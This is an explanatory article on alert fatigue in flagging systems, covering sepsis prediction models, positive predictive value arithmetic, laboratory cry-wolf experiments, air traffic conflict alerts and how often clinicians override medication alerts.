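# Alert fatigue and overrides in AI flagging systems

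## What is a flagging system, and what counts as an override?

A flagging system is software that scores cases and alerts a person when a score is high enough or a case meets a fixed rule. Hospitals use flagging systems to watch for patients whose condition is worsening and for prescriptions that could cause harm. Other organisations use them to look for intruders on their computer networks, and send those alerts to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors their systems and investigates security alerts. In each setting, a person has to decide how to respond to the alert. That person overrides the alert by dismissing it or by carrying on without taking the recommended action.

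These systems usually look for rare events, and most alerts for a rare event are false even if the software is fairly accurate. People who receive many false alerts may then ignore the true ones too, a problem researchers call alert fatigue.

Hospital alerts for sepsis show how this comes about. The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Sepsis* (2024) describes sepsis as a life-threatening condition in which the immune system reacts to an infection so strongly that organs begin to fail. It says treatment works best when started early. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) recommend giving antimicrobial drugs ideally within an hour of recognising probable or definite sepsis, though they rate the evidence for that timing as very low certainty. They also recommend that hospitals screen acutely ill, high-risk patients, based on evidence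 they rate as moderate certainty.

### From patient record to alert

COMPOSER is a sepsis prediction model that went live in two San Diego emergency departments in December 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes how it turns patient data into alerts. Every hour, software collects each patient's vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, other illnesses and medications from the electronic record. A neural network uses these to score the risk that sepsis will begin within the next four hours. If the patient's data differ too much from the model's training data, the software labels the case "indeterminate" to reduce false alarms.

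The system then compares the score with the alert threshold and raises an alert if the score is at or above it. The San Diego team set the threshold so that the model would catch 80% of sepsis cases. A lower threshold would catch more cases but also produce more false alerts, so the right setting depends on how serious a missed case is compared with a false alert.

When a score is above the threshold, the software writes the score and the main reasons for it into the patient's record, but an alert appears only when a nurse opens that patient's chart. The team chose nurses because they open charts often, whereas an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients at a time. The nurse can then select one of three answers: no infection suspected, sepsis treatment or workup already in progress, or will notify the physician immediately. Each answer also silences further alerts on the same case,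 for 8 hours if the nurse suspects no infection and for 12 hours after either of the other answers.

COMPOSER is a learned system, meaning that its developers used past patients' records to set how much each measurement counts toward the score. A rule-based system applies conditions that people wrote in advance. The trial protocol *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* gives an example based on a bedside score called qSOFA. A patient gets one point each for systolic blood pressure of 100 mmHg or less, 22 or more breaths a minute, and altered consciousness, and two points within 12 hours trigger an alert. (The SCCM panel now prefers several other rule-based scores to qSOFA as a single screening tool.) A nurse can check such a rule at the bedside in a minute, which nobody can do with a neural network like COMPOSER, although COMPOSER's advisory lists the measurements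 that contributed most to the score.

A learned score gives a hospital more thresholds to choose from than qSOFA, whose total can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3. Version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, a learned model from the hospital software company Epic Systems, gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The score ranks patients by risk but is not a probability, and each health system picks its own threshold (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). By Epic's count, 731 hospitals were using this version in August 2025.

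Systems also differ in how much they interrupt other work. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026) defines an interruptive alert as a pop-up that the user has to act on or acknowledge. A non-interruptive alert waits until someone looks at it. The emergency department tool in *Diagnostic accuracy of a screening electronic alert tool for severe sepsis* sends its alert to a nurse's work list, and the nurse then pages a physician. In the Mayo Clinic intensive care unit in *Comparison of methods of alert acknowledgement by critical care clinicians*, the alert is a yellow icon that turns green once staff complete the first set of treatment steps. COMPOSER's advisory falls in between, since it appears unasked but the nurse can leave the chart without answering. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical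 Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026), a review of prediction models in clinical use, notes that pop-ups can prompt immediate action but interrupt work, while icons and dashboards disturb people less but are easier to overlook.

### How many of the alerts are true

The same few measures apply to every flagging system, whether rule-based or learned. To define them, suppose a hospital has 10,000 admissions and 400 of these patients have sepsis. The base rate, the share of all cases in which the event is present, is 4%. This is realistic, since *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) found base rates between 2.2% and 7.1% in four US health systems.

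Suppose also that the system's sensitivity and specificity are both 80%. Sensitivity is the share of events that the system flags, so it flags 320 of the 400 patients with sepsis and misses 80. Specificity is the share of cases without the event that the system leaves unflagged, so it leaves 7,680 of the 9,600 patients without sepsis unflagged and raises false alerts on the other 1,920.

Staff therefore receive 2,240 alerts, of which 320 are true. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are true, is 320 divided by 2,240, or about 14%. The number needed to evaluate is 1 divided by the PPV, or 7, meaning that staff check seven flagged patients on average to find one with sepsis.

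It is easy to expect that a system with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity will be right in 80% of its alerts. But sensitivity is a share of the patients with sepsis, and PPV is a share of the alerts. Patients without sepsis outnumber patients with it by 24 to 1, so a 20% error rate in the larger group produces far more alerts than an 80% success rate in the smaller one. In general:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

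The same calculation is quicker with odds. Sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity) is the likelihood ratio, which in the example is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. Before any alert, the odds that a patient has sepsis are 1 to 24. An alert multiplies those odds by 4, giving 4 to 24, or 1 to 6. A flagged patient is between three and four times as likely to have sepsis as the average patient, but there are still six false alerts for each true one. For true alerts to be as common as false ones at this base rate, the likelihood ratio would have to be 24, which at 80% sensitivity requires a specificity of about 96.7%.

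In the next table, sensitivity and specificity stay at 80% and only the base rate changes. The rows for 2.2% and 7.1% use the lowest and highest base rates that Wong and colleagues found.

| Base rate | True alerts per 10,000 admissions | False alerts per 10,000 admissions | PPV | Number needed to evaluate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 1,980 | 3.9% | 25.8 |
| 2.2% | 176 | 1,956 | 8.3% | 12.1 |
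| 4% | 320 | 1,920 | 14.3% | 7.0 |
| 7.1% | 568 | 1,858 | 23.4% | 4.3 |
| 20% | 1,600 | 1,600 | 50.0% | 2.0 |

Two hospitals with base rates of 2.2% and 7.1% would get similar numbers of alerts from this system, 2,132 and 2,426, but the share of true alerts (the PPV) would be almost three times as high at the second. The PPV at one hospital is therefore a poor guide to the PPV at another, even if the software performs equally well at both.

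In practice, the base rate seldom changes alone. Tuttle and colleagues tested the Epic model at three hospitals near Boston, using the same threshold for all patients. PPV was lower in patients over 69 than in those under 34 (13.7% against 22.9%), even though sepsis was ten times as common in the older group (7.0% against 0.7%), which by the arithmetic above should have made its PPV much higher. Specificity was only 67.8% in the older group, against 99.2% in the younger, so the threshold produced many more false alerts among older patients, enough to outweigh the difference in base rate.

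Developers often summarise a model with a different number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), also called the C-statistic. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. It does not depend on the base rate, and Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, argued that it can therefore mislead hospitals when the event is rare. For example, COMPOSER's AUROC in emergency departments is about 0.94, where 1 would be perfect, but at the San Diego threshold its PPV was 20.1%, or about four false alerts for every true one.

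The worked example counts each admission once. A model that produces a new score every 15 minutes can flag the same patient many times, so the PPV per patient may differ a lot from the PPV per score. Neither figure measures the alert burden, which is the number of alerts a person receives in a given time and the work they cause. The burden depends on how many people share the alerts. COMPOSER produced 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse.

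### What people do with an alert

Four things can happen to an alert. The person may never see it, for example because nobody opens the chart or looks at the icon. The person may see it and dismiss it without reading it. The person may read it, think about the patient and decide against its recommendation. Or the person may act on it. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) count both active dismissals and failures to respond as overrides, so a broad count of overrides can include the first three outcomes.

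Computer logs don't distinguish these responses well. When a San Diego nurse left the chart without choosing an answer, the system recorded "no acknowledgement", which happened with 5.9% of alerts. Some of those nurses may have read the advisory and judged it wrong, and others may not have read it at all. An answer of "no infection suspected" is just as ambiguous, because the nurse may have looked carefully at the patient or just wanted to clear the screen. Logs can also miss overrides. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, many physicians dropped a prescription when an alert appeared and then entered it again. The researchers counted a prescription re-entered within 48 hours as an override, although the first log entry looked like acceptance.

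Overriding an alert can be the correct response to a true alert as well as a false one. *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Van der Sijs, 2009) gives reasons for overriding medication alerts, which appear as a doctor enters a prescription. The record may be wrong, for example by still listing an allergy the patient does not have. The patient may have taken the same combination of drugs before without trouble. Or the doctor may know the risk, have no good alternative and plan to monitor the patient for side effects. With sepsis alerts, the usual reason is that staff already know about the sepsis, which is why COMPOSER offers "treatment or workup in progress" as an answer. One clinician whom Khan and Schnipper interviewed could not remember ever catching a new case of sepsis because of the alert.

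Acting on an alert can also be a mistake. Van der Sijs points out that a doctor who cancels a needed drug because of an alert has made a medication error. A patient with a false sepsis alert may receive unnecessary antibiotics. Reviewers therefore have to judge the response separately from the alert. An override is inappropriate if reviewers, using stated criteria, judge that it should not have happened.

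People also respond to the absence of an alert. Compliance means acting when the system raises an alert, and reliance means not acting or checking when there is no alert. In the worked example, 7,760 patients have no alert, and the system has missed 80 of them, about 1 in 97. A nurse who relies completely on the system will not look for those 80.

A high override rate is thus weak evidence that anything has gone wrong. A nurse who receives all 2,240 alerts, correctly dismisses the 1,920 false ones and acts on the 320 true ones makes no mistakes but has an override rate of 86%. If the nurse grows tired of the alerts and also dismisses half of the true ones, the override rate rises only to 93%, but 160 patients with sepsis who need treatment go without a response. The system still has a sensitivity of 80%, but the system and the nurse together now catch only 160 of the 400 cases, or 40%.

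The working definition of alert fatigue is a lasting fall in appropriate responses caused by too many alerts, or too many irrelevant ones. Dismissing a false alert counts as an appropriate response. The definition follows a proposal by Ray and colleagues, who would measure the fall against an earlier baseline and adjust for other causes, such as a busy winter on the wards that could make responses worse for a few months. Researchers have yet to validate the measure, and they still disagree about how to detect alert fatigue in practice.

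## Why do people respond less to alerts that are often false?

Researchers disagree about how to detect alert fatigue partly because they disagree about its cause. The best-known explanation is learned distrust, or the "cry wolf" effect, in which people who have seen many false alerts start to ignore true ones. If distrust is the cause, people should respond more slowly or less often as the share of false alerts grows. Distrust might also spread to the rest of what the system does, so that people stop assuming all is well when there is no alert.

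Another explanation is response matching, which psychologists call probability matching. In this account, people act on a share of alerts roughly equal to the share that are true, the positive predictive value (PPV). If 30% of alerts are true, they act on about 30%, even when they can't tell which ones are true. Their response rate should then rise and fall smoothly with the PPV.

People may also be reasonably saving effort, since someone with other work to do gains little by answering an alert that is probably false. This explanation predicts all-or-nothing behaviour, in which a person answers nearly every alert when the PPV is above some threshold and hardly any when it is below.

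The two remaining explanations, overload and desensitisation, come up mostly in medicine. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, by Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, compares them. Overload means people have too many alerts and too much complicated work to sort the useful alerts from the useless ones, so they should respond less as alerts and complexity increase. Desensitisation means people get used to a particular alert, so they should respond most when it is new and less over time, even if nothing else changes.

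These explanations can all be partly true, but they suggest different remedies. An overloaded clinician needs fewer useless alerts. A desensitised one might respond again if a familiar alert looked different. Neither change would do much for someone who ignores alerts because most are false and checking them takes too long.

### When ignoring alerts is the best choice

Suppose a person can't check whether an alert is true, and earns 2 points for a correct decision and loses 2 for a wrong one. If the PPV (the share of alerts that are true) is 30%, acting on every alert is right 30% of the time and ignoring every alert is right 70% of the time. A person who matches the PPV acts on 30% of alerts and is right about 30% of those, then ignores the other 70% and is right about 70% of those. That makes 9% plus 49%, or 58% correct, which is worse than ignoring every alert.

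The best rule depends on what each mistake costs. A person who cannot check should act on an alert if:

PPV > cost of acting on a false alert ÷ (cost of acting on a false alert + cost of ignoring a true one)

If ignoring a true alert does as much harm as acting on a false one, responding makes sense when the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are true, is above 50%. If ignoring a true alert does nine times as much harm, the threshold drops to 10%. Ignoring alerts with the same PPV can therefore be sensible in a laboratory game but reckless in a power plant.

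*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) used the equal payoffs above in four experiments with 256 students. Each participant ran a simulated chemical plant. Containers passed a control station several times a minute, and an alarm system showed a green light if it classified the contents as sound and a red light if it classified them as faulty. The participant had five seconds to send each container for rework or let it pass. Meanwhile, the participant had to do mental arithmetic to order chemicals, earning 1.5 points for each correct order.

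The alarm system had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60% throughout. The researchers varied only the base rate of faulty containers, from 5% to 81%, which raised the share of alarms that were correct from 10% to 90%. Participants first practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer for each mistake, and then saw a table of the system's actual hits and errors, so they knew before the main trials how often the alarms were false.

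In the first experiment, 56 participants could not check whether an alarm was true. By the second block of 100 containers, those with a PPV of 10% acted on about 16% of alarms, while those with a PPV of 70% or 90% acted on almost all of them. The averages at a PPV of 50% or less looked like response matching. An earlier experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, which tested PPVs of 25%, 50% and 75%, had also suggested response matching. Only about 10% of its participants answered all or none of the alarms.

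But individuals in the plant experiment responded very differently from one another. Of the 35 people whose alarms had a PPV of 50% or less, 16 ignored at least 90% of alarms, 16 acted on some and ignored others, and three acted on nearly all of them. If some people always respond and others never do, the group's average response rate can be close to the PPV even though no individual's rate is.

Even the 16 participants who mixed their responses did not closely match their response rate to the PPV. They acted on 20%, 47% and 66% of alarms when the PPV was 10%, 30% and 50%, respectively. Manzey and colleagues found no statistically significant difference from matching at 30%, but that comparison included only five people, and its gap of 17 percentage points was the largest of the three. The researchers suggest that these participants were reluctant to ignore an alarm altogether and settled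 on a compromise.

Saving effort explains more of the first experiment's results than matching does. Most people whose alarms had a high PPV acted on all of them, and many whose alarms had a low PPV acted on none. Participants with a PPV of 50% or less also completed more chemical orders, so ignoring alarms freed time for other work. But saving effort doesn't explain why 19 people kept answering alarms that were false at least half the time. Four others ignored nearly every alarm at a PPV of exactly 50%, where the payoffs gave no reason to prefer either response.

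### What changes when people can check

In the second experiment, 80 new participants could open a menu and look at a heat image of the container, which was always accurate. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they could not order chemicals. The researchers expected people to check mostly at intermediate PPVs, where an alarm is least informative about the container, and to keep ignoring alarms when 90% of them were false.

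Participants instead checked almost all of the alarms at low PPVs. Of the 32 people with a PPV of 10% or 30%, only two ignored more than half of the alarms, and nobody ignored 90% or more. Decisions about alarms were correct 98% of the time at a PPV of 10% and 95% of the time at 30%. Accuracy was lower at PPVs of 70% (82%) and 90% (87%), where people more often trusted the alarm without checking. The cry-wolf effect, which was common in the first experiment, almost disappeared even though the alarms were just as unreliable.

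People also treated the two kinds of mistake differently, even though both lost them 2 points. At a PPV of 90%, many accepted a 10% chance of reworking a sound container, but at a PPV of 10%, hardly anyone accepted the same chance of letting a faulty one through. The story about a chemical plant may have made a missed fault seem worse than its 2-point penalty. Manzey and colleagues also suggest that people may find it more forgivable to err by following a machine than by ignoring it.

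All this checking probably cost participants money. At a PPV of 10%, about four of the 42 alarms in a block were true, so catching all four earned 16 points more than ignoring every alarm. But participants with low PPVs completed about 14 fewer orders per block than their counterparts in the first experiment, which lost them 21 points. The comparison is rough because the fall in orders is an average over three PPVs, but it suggests that people don't always ignore alerts when doing so would earn them more.

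The third experiment lengthened each check to about 14 seconds, and its 60 new participants checked only slightly less often. The fourth went back to the short check but added a second task, opening and closing valves to exchange coolant. With this extra work, people ignored most alarms when the PPV was 10%, and three of the 12 in that group ignored more than 90%. When the PPV was 70%, people now acted on most alarms without checking.

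| PPV | No way to check (experiment 1) | Eight-second check (experiment 2) | Eight-second check and extra task (experiment 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 of 12 people ignored nearly all alarms | Checked almost all | Ignored most |
| 30% | 5 of 11 ignored nearly all | Checked almost all | Mostly checked |
| 50% | 4 of 12 ignored nearly all, 7 mixed | Mostly checked | Mostly checked |
| 70% | 6 of 11 acted on nearly all, 5 mixed | Mostly checked | Mostly acted without checking |
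| 90% | All 10 acted on nearly all | Mostly acted without checking | Mostly acted without checking |

The fourth experiment is the closest to a hospital ward, where a nurse can examine the patient but has other things to do. It suggests that a low PPV does the most harm when the person is also busy. But an examination for sepsis is less conclusive than the heat image was, and it takes much longer than eight seconds. The students could also respond to an alarm with a few clicks, while responding in a real plant or hospital usually takes a lot of work, so people there may be less willing to act on alerts than the students were.

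### How false alerts affect trust in silence

The evidence so far concerns compliance, the response to alerts. Reliance, the response to silence, should depend instead on the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of silent cases in which there is no event. In the sepsis example from the previous section, the NPV was about 99%.

Human factors researcher Joachim Meyer argued in the early 2000s that compliance (acting on an alert) and reliance (assuming all is well when there is no alert) are separate. False alerts lower the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct, and should reduce compliance. Missed events lower the negative predictive value (NPV), the chance that nothing is wrong when there is no alert, and should reduce reliance. Someone could therefore ignore most of a smoke detector's alarms and still trust it when it is silent.

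*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students, who used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a hard-to-read gauge. The gauge left its safe range in 40 of the 80 trials, and the students had to press a key when it did. One group had no help. The second had an aid that spoke an alert for all 40 of these failures and gave no false alerts. The third group's aid also caught all 40 but gave 32 false alerts, for a PPV of 56%. The fourth group's aid gave no false alerts but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

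The false alerts slowed people's responses to true ones. Participants took an average of 1.69 seconds to respond when their aid gave many false alerts, compared with 0.37 seconds when their aid missed failures. People without any aid noticed the same kind of failure in 0.91 seconds. The group with false alerts was also worse than the unaided group at telling failures from normal readings, so these participants would have done better with the aid switched off.

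The researchers measured reliance by how well participants did the joystick task in the seconds before any alert or failure. The aid with false alerts never missed a failure, so participants could safely have ignored the gauge until the aid gave an alert. Yet they seem to have looked at the gauge anyway, because they tracked the target worse than the group with the perfect aid. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alerts damage both compliance and reliance, whereas misses damage only reliance.

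The researchers offer a few possible reasons. A false alert is easy to notice, so it may lower a person's trust in the whole system, including their trust that no alert means no problem. Frequent spoken alerts may also be distracting in themselves. Or people may look at the gauge early so that they can judge the next alert faster. The aid gave an alert in 72 of the 80 trials, so people had good reason to watch the gauge even if they trusted the aid to alert them when needed. The researchers doubted this last explanation because the group responded so slowly, but people who look early may still look again after the alert, which could slow them down.

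The study's broader conclusion, that false alerts do more harm than misses, is based mainly on the gauge task. Average tracking error was higher with false alerts than with misses (243 versus 182), but the difference was not statistically significant, and each group had only seven or eight people.

The plant experiments give little support to the idea that false alerts reduce reliance. When 90% of red lights were false, participants who could check the lights almost never checked a green one. But they were very sensitive to misses. When NPV fell from 98% to 93%, the share of green lights they checked rose from almost none to about 40%. With the extra task, it rose only to about 9%. The plant and gauge experiments may have measured different things. Students in the plant had to give up eight seconds to check a green light, while students with the gauge only had to glance down, which they might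 do even if their distrust was mild.

More false alerts can help if the system also misses fewer events. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots keep a cursor on target while watching a traffic display for aircraft that would pass too close. In one experiment, the two-level version of the alert gave 10 false alerts and missed 10 events. In the other, the researchers lowered the alert threshold, which resulted in 16 false alerts, 4 misses and a PPV of about 70%.

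With the lower threshold, pilots took about a second longer to respond in some conditions, a mild cry-wolf effect. But they identified conflicts much more accurately and kept the cursor closer to its target, presumably because they spent less time looking for conflicts that the system had missed. Each experiment used a different group of 12 pilots, and the researchers could not fully explain such a large gain in accuracy. They warn against expecting the same benefit when the PPV is well below 50%, as it is for most of the sepsis alerts described earlier.

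### Overload and desensitisation in clinical records

Clinicians work with alerts for years, whereas participants in laboratory studies use an alarm for about an hour. Ancker and colleagues looked for signs of overload and desensitisation in the records of 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York City, from January 2010 to June 2013. The records contained about 1.27 million reminders, for example to offer a vaccine or order a diabetes test, and about 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies.

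The test of overload compared clinicians with each other. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no clear difference to how often the clinician accepted alerts. In relative terms, however, acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit and 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. A reminder counted as a repeat if the same clinician had already received it for the same patient that year, and about a quarter of reminders were repeats.

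Much of the 30% drop could come from clinicians having time to act on only so many reminders in a visit. A typical clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit and accepted about 19% of them, or roughly 0.6 per visit. If that clinician received one more reminder and still accepted 0.6, the acceptance rate would fall by 24%. This kind of overload could lower the acceptance rate even if clinicians paid as much attention to each reminder and trusted it as much as before.

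The result for repeats also has more than one explanation. Ancker and colleagues used repeats as a proxy for uninformative alerts because they could not review more than a million alerts by hand. When a clinician overrode a reminder the first time, later repeats were overridden 88% of the time, compared with 52% when the clinician accepted it the first time. A clinician who had a good reason to override a reminder may still have that reason when it repeats. A reminder that isn't acted on may also reappear at the next visit, so low acceptance could cause repeats as well as result from them.

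Contrary to a simple overload account, clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders. The researchers suspect that this reflects some unmeasured difference between patients, such as how many drugs they take. The drug alerts were little use for testing either explanation, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them and the rate could hardly fall further.

To test for desensitisation, the researchers tracked acceptance of reminders from the month each was introduced. Only six new reminders, covering 46 clinicians, had enough data. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one, a flu vaccine reminder for people over 65. That drop probably had nothing to do with desensitisation, because more of those patients would have had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season. Acceptance of two other reminders rose slowly over six months and then fell slowly,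 and the other three showed no clear trend.

Ancker and colleagues conclude that the records show no evidence of desensitisation, but the study covered only six new reminders, so this is weak evidence that desensitisation doesn't happen. The clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year and may have become used to reminders in general before the six new ones arrived. By contrast, Embi and Leonard found that doctors' response rate to alerts asking them to refer patients to a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

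Overload is the better supported of the two explanations, though not every study supports it. In a randomised trial by Baseman and colleagues, each additional public health message that health workers received per week cut their odds of remembering a message's content by 41%. But an earlier review of medication alerts found no relation between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode.

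### Why air traffic controllers do not seem to cry wolf

The strongest evidence against a general cry-wolf effect comes from air traffic control. Controllers get a conflict alert when software predicts that two aircraft will soon pass closer than the rules allow. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 495 such alerts. Overall, 45% were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58%.

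Wickens and colleagues did not find more unanswered true alerts or slower responses at centres with more false alerts, as would be expected if false alerts taught controllers to ignore true ones. Controllers at those centres left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that the additional ones were true. A conference version of the work, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), gives slightly different totals (497 alerts, 47% of them false) but reaches the same conclusion. It also reports that centres with more false alerts did not have more cases of aircraft coming too close to each other.

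The PPV here was about 55%, much higher than for most sepsis alerts, which may be part of the reason. Controllers also watch the aircraft on radar continuously, and they often changed a flight path before the alert went off.

In *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007) matched 607 conflict alerts with recordings of controllers' radio calls for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Controllers gave no response to 62% of alerts at centres that handle aircraft between airports, and to 44% at facilities near airports. None of these cases led to an operational error, such as a loss of the required separation. In 67% of the cases where controllers did respond, they had done so before the alert.

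Many of the alerts were correct by the software's rules but still useless. For example, a controller might already have told a pilot to turn, but the radar at the larger centres updated only every 12 seconds and had not yet registered the turn. At those centres, 31% of conflict alerts disappeared by the next update. Other unnecessary alerts involved military aircraft that were flying close together on purpose. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that between 81% and 87% of conflict alerts were unnecessary in this broader sense. Under the broad definition of an override in the previous section, the controllers overrode a high proportion of alerts, and no errors resulted.

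However, researchers can only see a cry-wolf effect in these studies when a true alert warns of a danger the controller has not already noticed. Controllers who anticipate most conflicts rarely get such alerts, so the records contain little evidence of how they would respond to a real surprise. Wickens and colleagues did find that when a conflict was hard to visualise from the flight paths, controllers depended more on the system to warn them yet complied less with its alerts, which hints at a problem. Comparing only a handful of centres could also easily miss a modest effect of false alerts.

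Air traffic controllers can get annoyed by alerts too. The Federal Aviation Administration asked for the 2007 analysis after several incidents in which controllers appeared not to have responded properly to alerts. In the 1990s, accident investigators found that someone at one facility had muffled the speaker for low-altitude warnings with paper and masking tape.

In *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, Diack, Blundell and Li reviewed 315 short-term conflict alerts in West African upper airspace between January and November 2023. Experienced controllers judged 313 of them false, a PPV of 0.6%. Most of the false alerts occurred because the software failed to combine radar and satellite-based position reports, so it treated one aircraft as two and warned that they were about to collide.

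None of the alerts involved an actual incident. In a survey of 26 controllers, 73% said that they examined a false alert before acknowledging it, and 27% said that they simply suppressed it because such alerts were so frequent. The majority's answer resembles what the students did when they had the means and time to check an alarm, though people may describe themselves as more careful than they are. The system also produced only about one of these alerts a day for the whole airspace, whereas the clinicians in New York received more than three reminders at every visit.

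## How often do clinicians override medication alerts, and how often are they wrong to?

Medication alerts provide the longest record of how clinicians respond to alerts. Hospitals had them years before machine-learning sepsis models, and the software usually logs each alert with the clinician's response. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, the earliest with data from the last three months of 2000.

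Most of these systems are rule-based. To check for drug interactions, the software uses a list of drug pairs that can do harm together, usually graded by severity. Suppose a doctor orders the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a patient who takes warfarin, which prevents blood clots. The software checks the new drug against the patient's medication list and finds this pair, which can cause dangerous bleeding. It then halts the order and shows an alert. The doctor can cancel the order or override the alert, often after picking a reason from a menu.

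If the medication list is up to date, the software seldom matches drugs to a rule incorrectly, but a match only means that both drugs are on the list. The rule often doesn't account for whether the patient has taken both for years, or whether the doctor has already ordered extra blood tests to watch for bleeding. Many medication alerts therefore resemble the air traffic alerts about conflicts that controllers had already resolved.

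### Override rates

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint review of 44 studies, gives a pooled estimate that clinicians override 79.8% of interaction alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Of the 44 studies, 25 reported how clinicians responded to alerts. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%, so the average is a poor predictor of the rate at any one hospital.

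Rates for medication alerts of all kinds vary even more, from 46.2% to 96.2% in the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) found that prescribers at the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital overrode 98.9% of 101,492 drug allergy alerts in 2023. A Canadian study, *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* (2026), reports a rate of 98% for 850,672 medication alerts in the same year. But *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* found that doctors in an academic emergency department overrode 63.8% of 102,887 alerts.

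A large number of alerts doesn't by itself explain a high override rate. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers 4.4 million alerts at two Saudi hospitals between June 2015 and December 2017. Clinicians overrode 95.2% of them, and almost 80% warned of a duplicate drug. Inpatient orders produced more than three alerts per drug ordered and outpatient orders about 0.4, but clinicians overrode a slightly smaller share of the inpatient alerts (93.6% against 97.8%). The two departments may have had different kinds of alerts, and both rates are so high that a modest effect of volume would be hard to see.

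Some of the variation comes from how researchers count overrides. The Canadian researchers checked 65 logged overrides against patients' charts and could confirm only 88% of them, because some of the alerts were missing from the charts. One group quoted earlier also counted a prescription as an override if the doctor dropped it and soon re-entered it, which raises the rate.

Overrides of non-interruptive alerts have to be measured another way. *Event Analysis for Automated Estimation of Absent and Persistent Medication Alerts* checked whether each of 11,428 such alerts was still present later. It found that 56.1% of the alerts had disappeared, and the figure for interaction alerts was 80.9%. If every alert that disappeared had been accepted, the hospital's acceptance rate for interaction alerts would be about as high as the override rate elsewhere. But an alert also disappears when a doctor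 stops one of the drugs for an unrelated reason, so the true acceptance rate was probably lower.

### How reviewers judge an override

Since many overrides are correct, researchers review patients' charts to find out how many are mistakes. According to Poly and colleagues, a team of doctors, pharmacists and nurses usually writes criteria for each type of alert, based on guidelines and earlier studies. For a dose alert, an override might count as correct under the criteria if the patient has tolerated the dose before or the clinician plans to monitor them. Reviewers then compare the clinician's stated reason with the criteria and the chart, and settle disagreements by discussion.

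Reviewers within a study agree closely, with kappa values from 0.79 to 0.97 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But across the studies in the review by O'Sullivan and colleagues, the share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%.

Two of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed show that clinicians' behaviour may account for little of this range. Both covered January 2009 to December 2011 and found that clinicians overrode 60% of interaction alerts. Reviewers judged 68% of those overrides appropriate in the study by Slight and colleagues, but only 12% in the study by Nanji and colleagues. The patients and drugs may have differed, but the criteria for judging appropriateness probably explain much of the gap. A high kappa can't reveal this problem, since it only shows that reviewers who use the same criteria agree.

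The criteria for judging an override matter most when the clinician's reason is a promise. "Will monitor" is among the most common reasons for overriding an interaction alert. A reviewer who takes it at face value will accept the override, but one who checks the chart for the blood test may not. The stated reason may also mean very little. At the Alabama hospital, the most common reason was "Interaction noted, will take precautions" (42.8%), and doctors told Masud and colleagues informally that they often pick a meaningless reason, such as the default option, because they expect the alert to be false.

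The share of overrides judged appropriate also depends on which alerts a study includes. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* covered 20 medication alerts that doctors overrode often, on the assumption that these were less relevant, and left out alerts that were hard to judge. Such a sample should have a higher share of appropriate overrides than usual. Poly and colleagues list one study in which no overrides of drug interaction alerts were appropriate, but it covered only a small set of overrides for which the clinician had chosen the reason "inaccurate warning".

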